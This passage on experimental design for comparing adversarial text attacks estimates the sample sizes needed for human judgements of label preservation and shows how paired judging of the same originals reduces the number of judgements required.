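Few low-resource studies have that many successful texts. If an evaluator attacks 134 texts, the average in Lent's study, and matches both attacks at 30% success, each attack yields about 40 texts to judge. With so few texts, the evaluator can detect only differences of nearly 30 points or more. Matching at a higher success rate gives more texts, but they will usually be worse.

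Judging both attacks' versions of the same originals can reduce the number of judgements needed. Suppose that only the first attack's version keeps the label for 15% of the originals, only the second's does for 5%, and both versions have the same outcome for the rest. The difference is again 10 points, but about 155 originals are enough. With three speakers per text, that is 930 judgements instead of 1,740, provided both attacks succeeded on all 155 originals.
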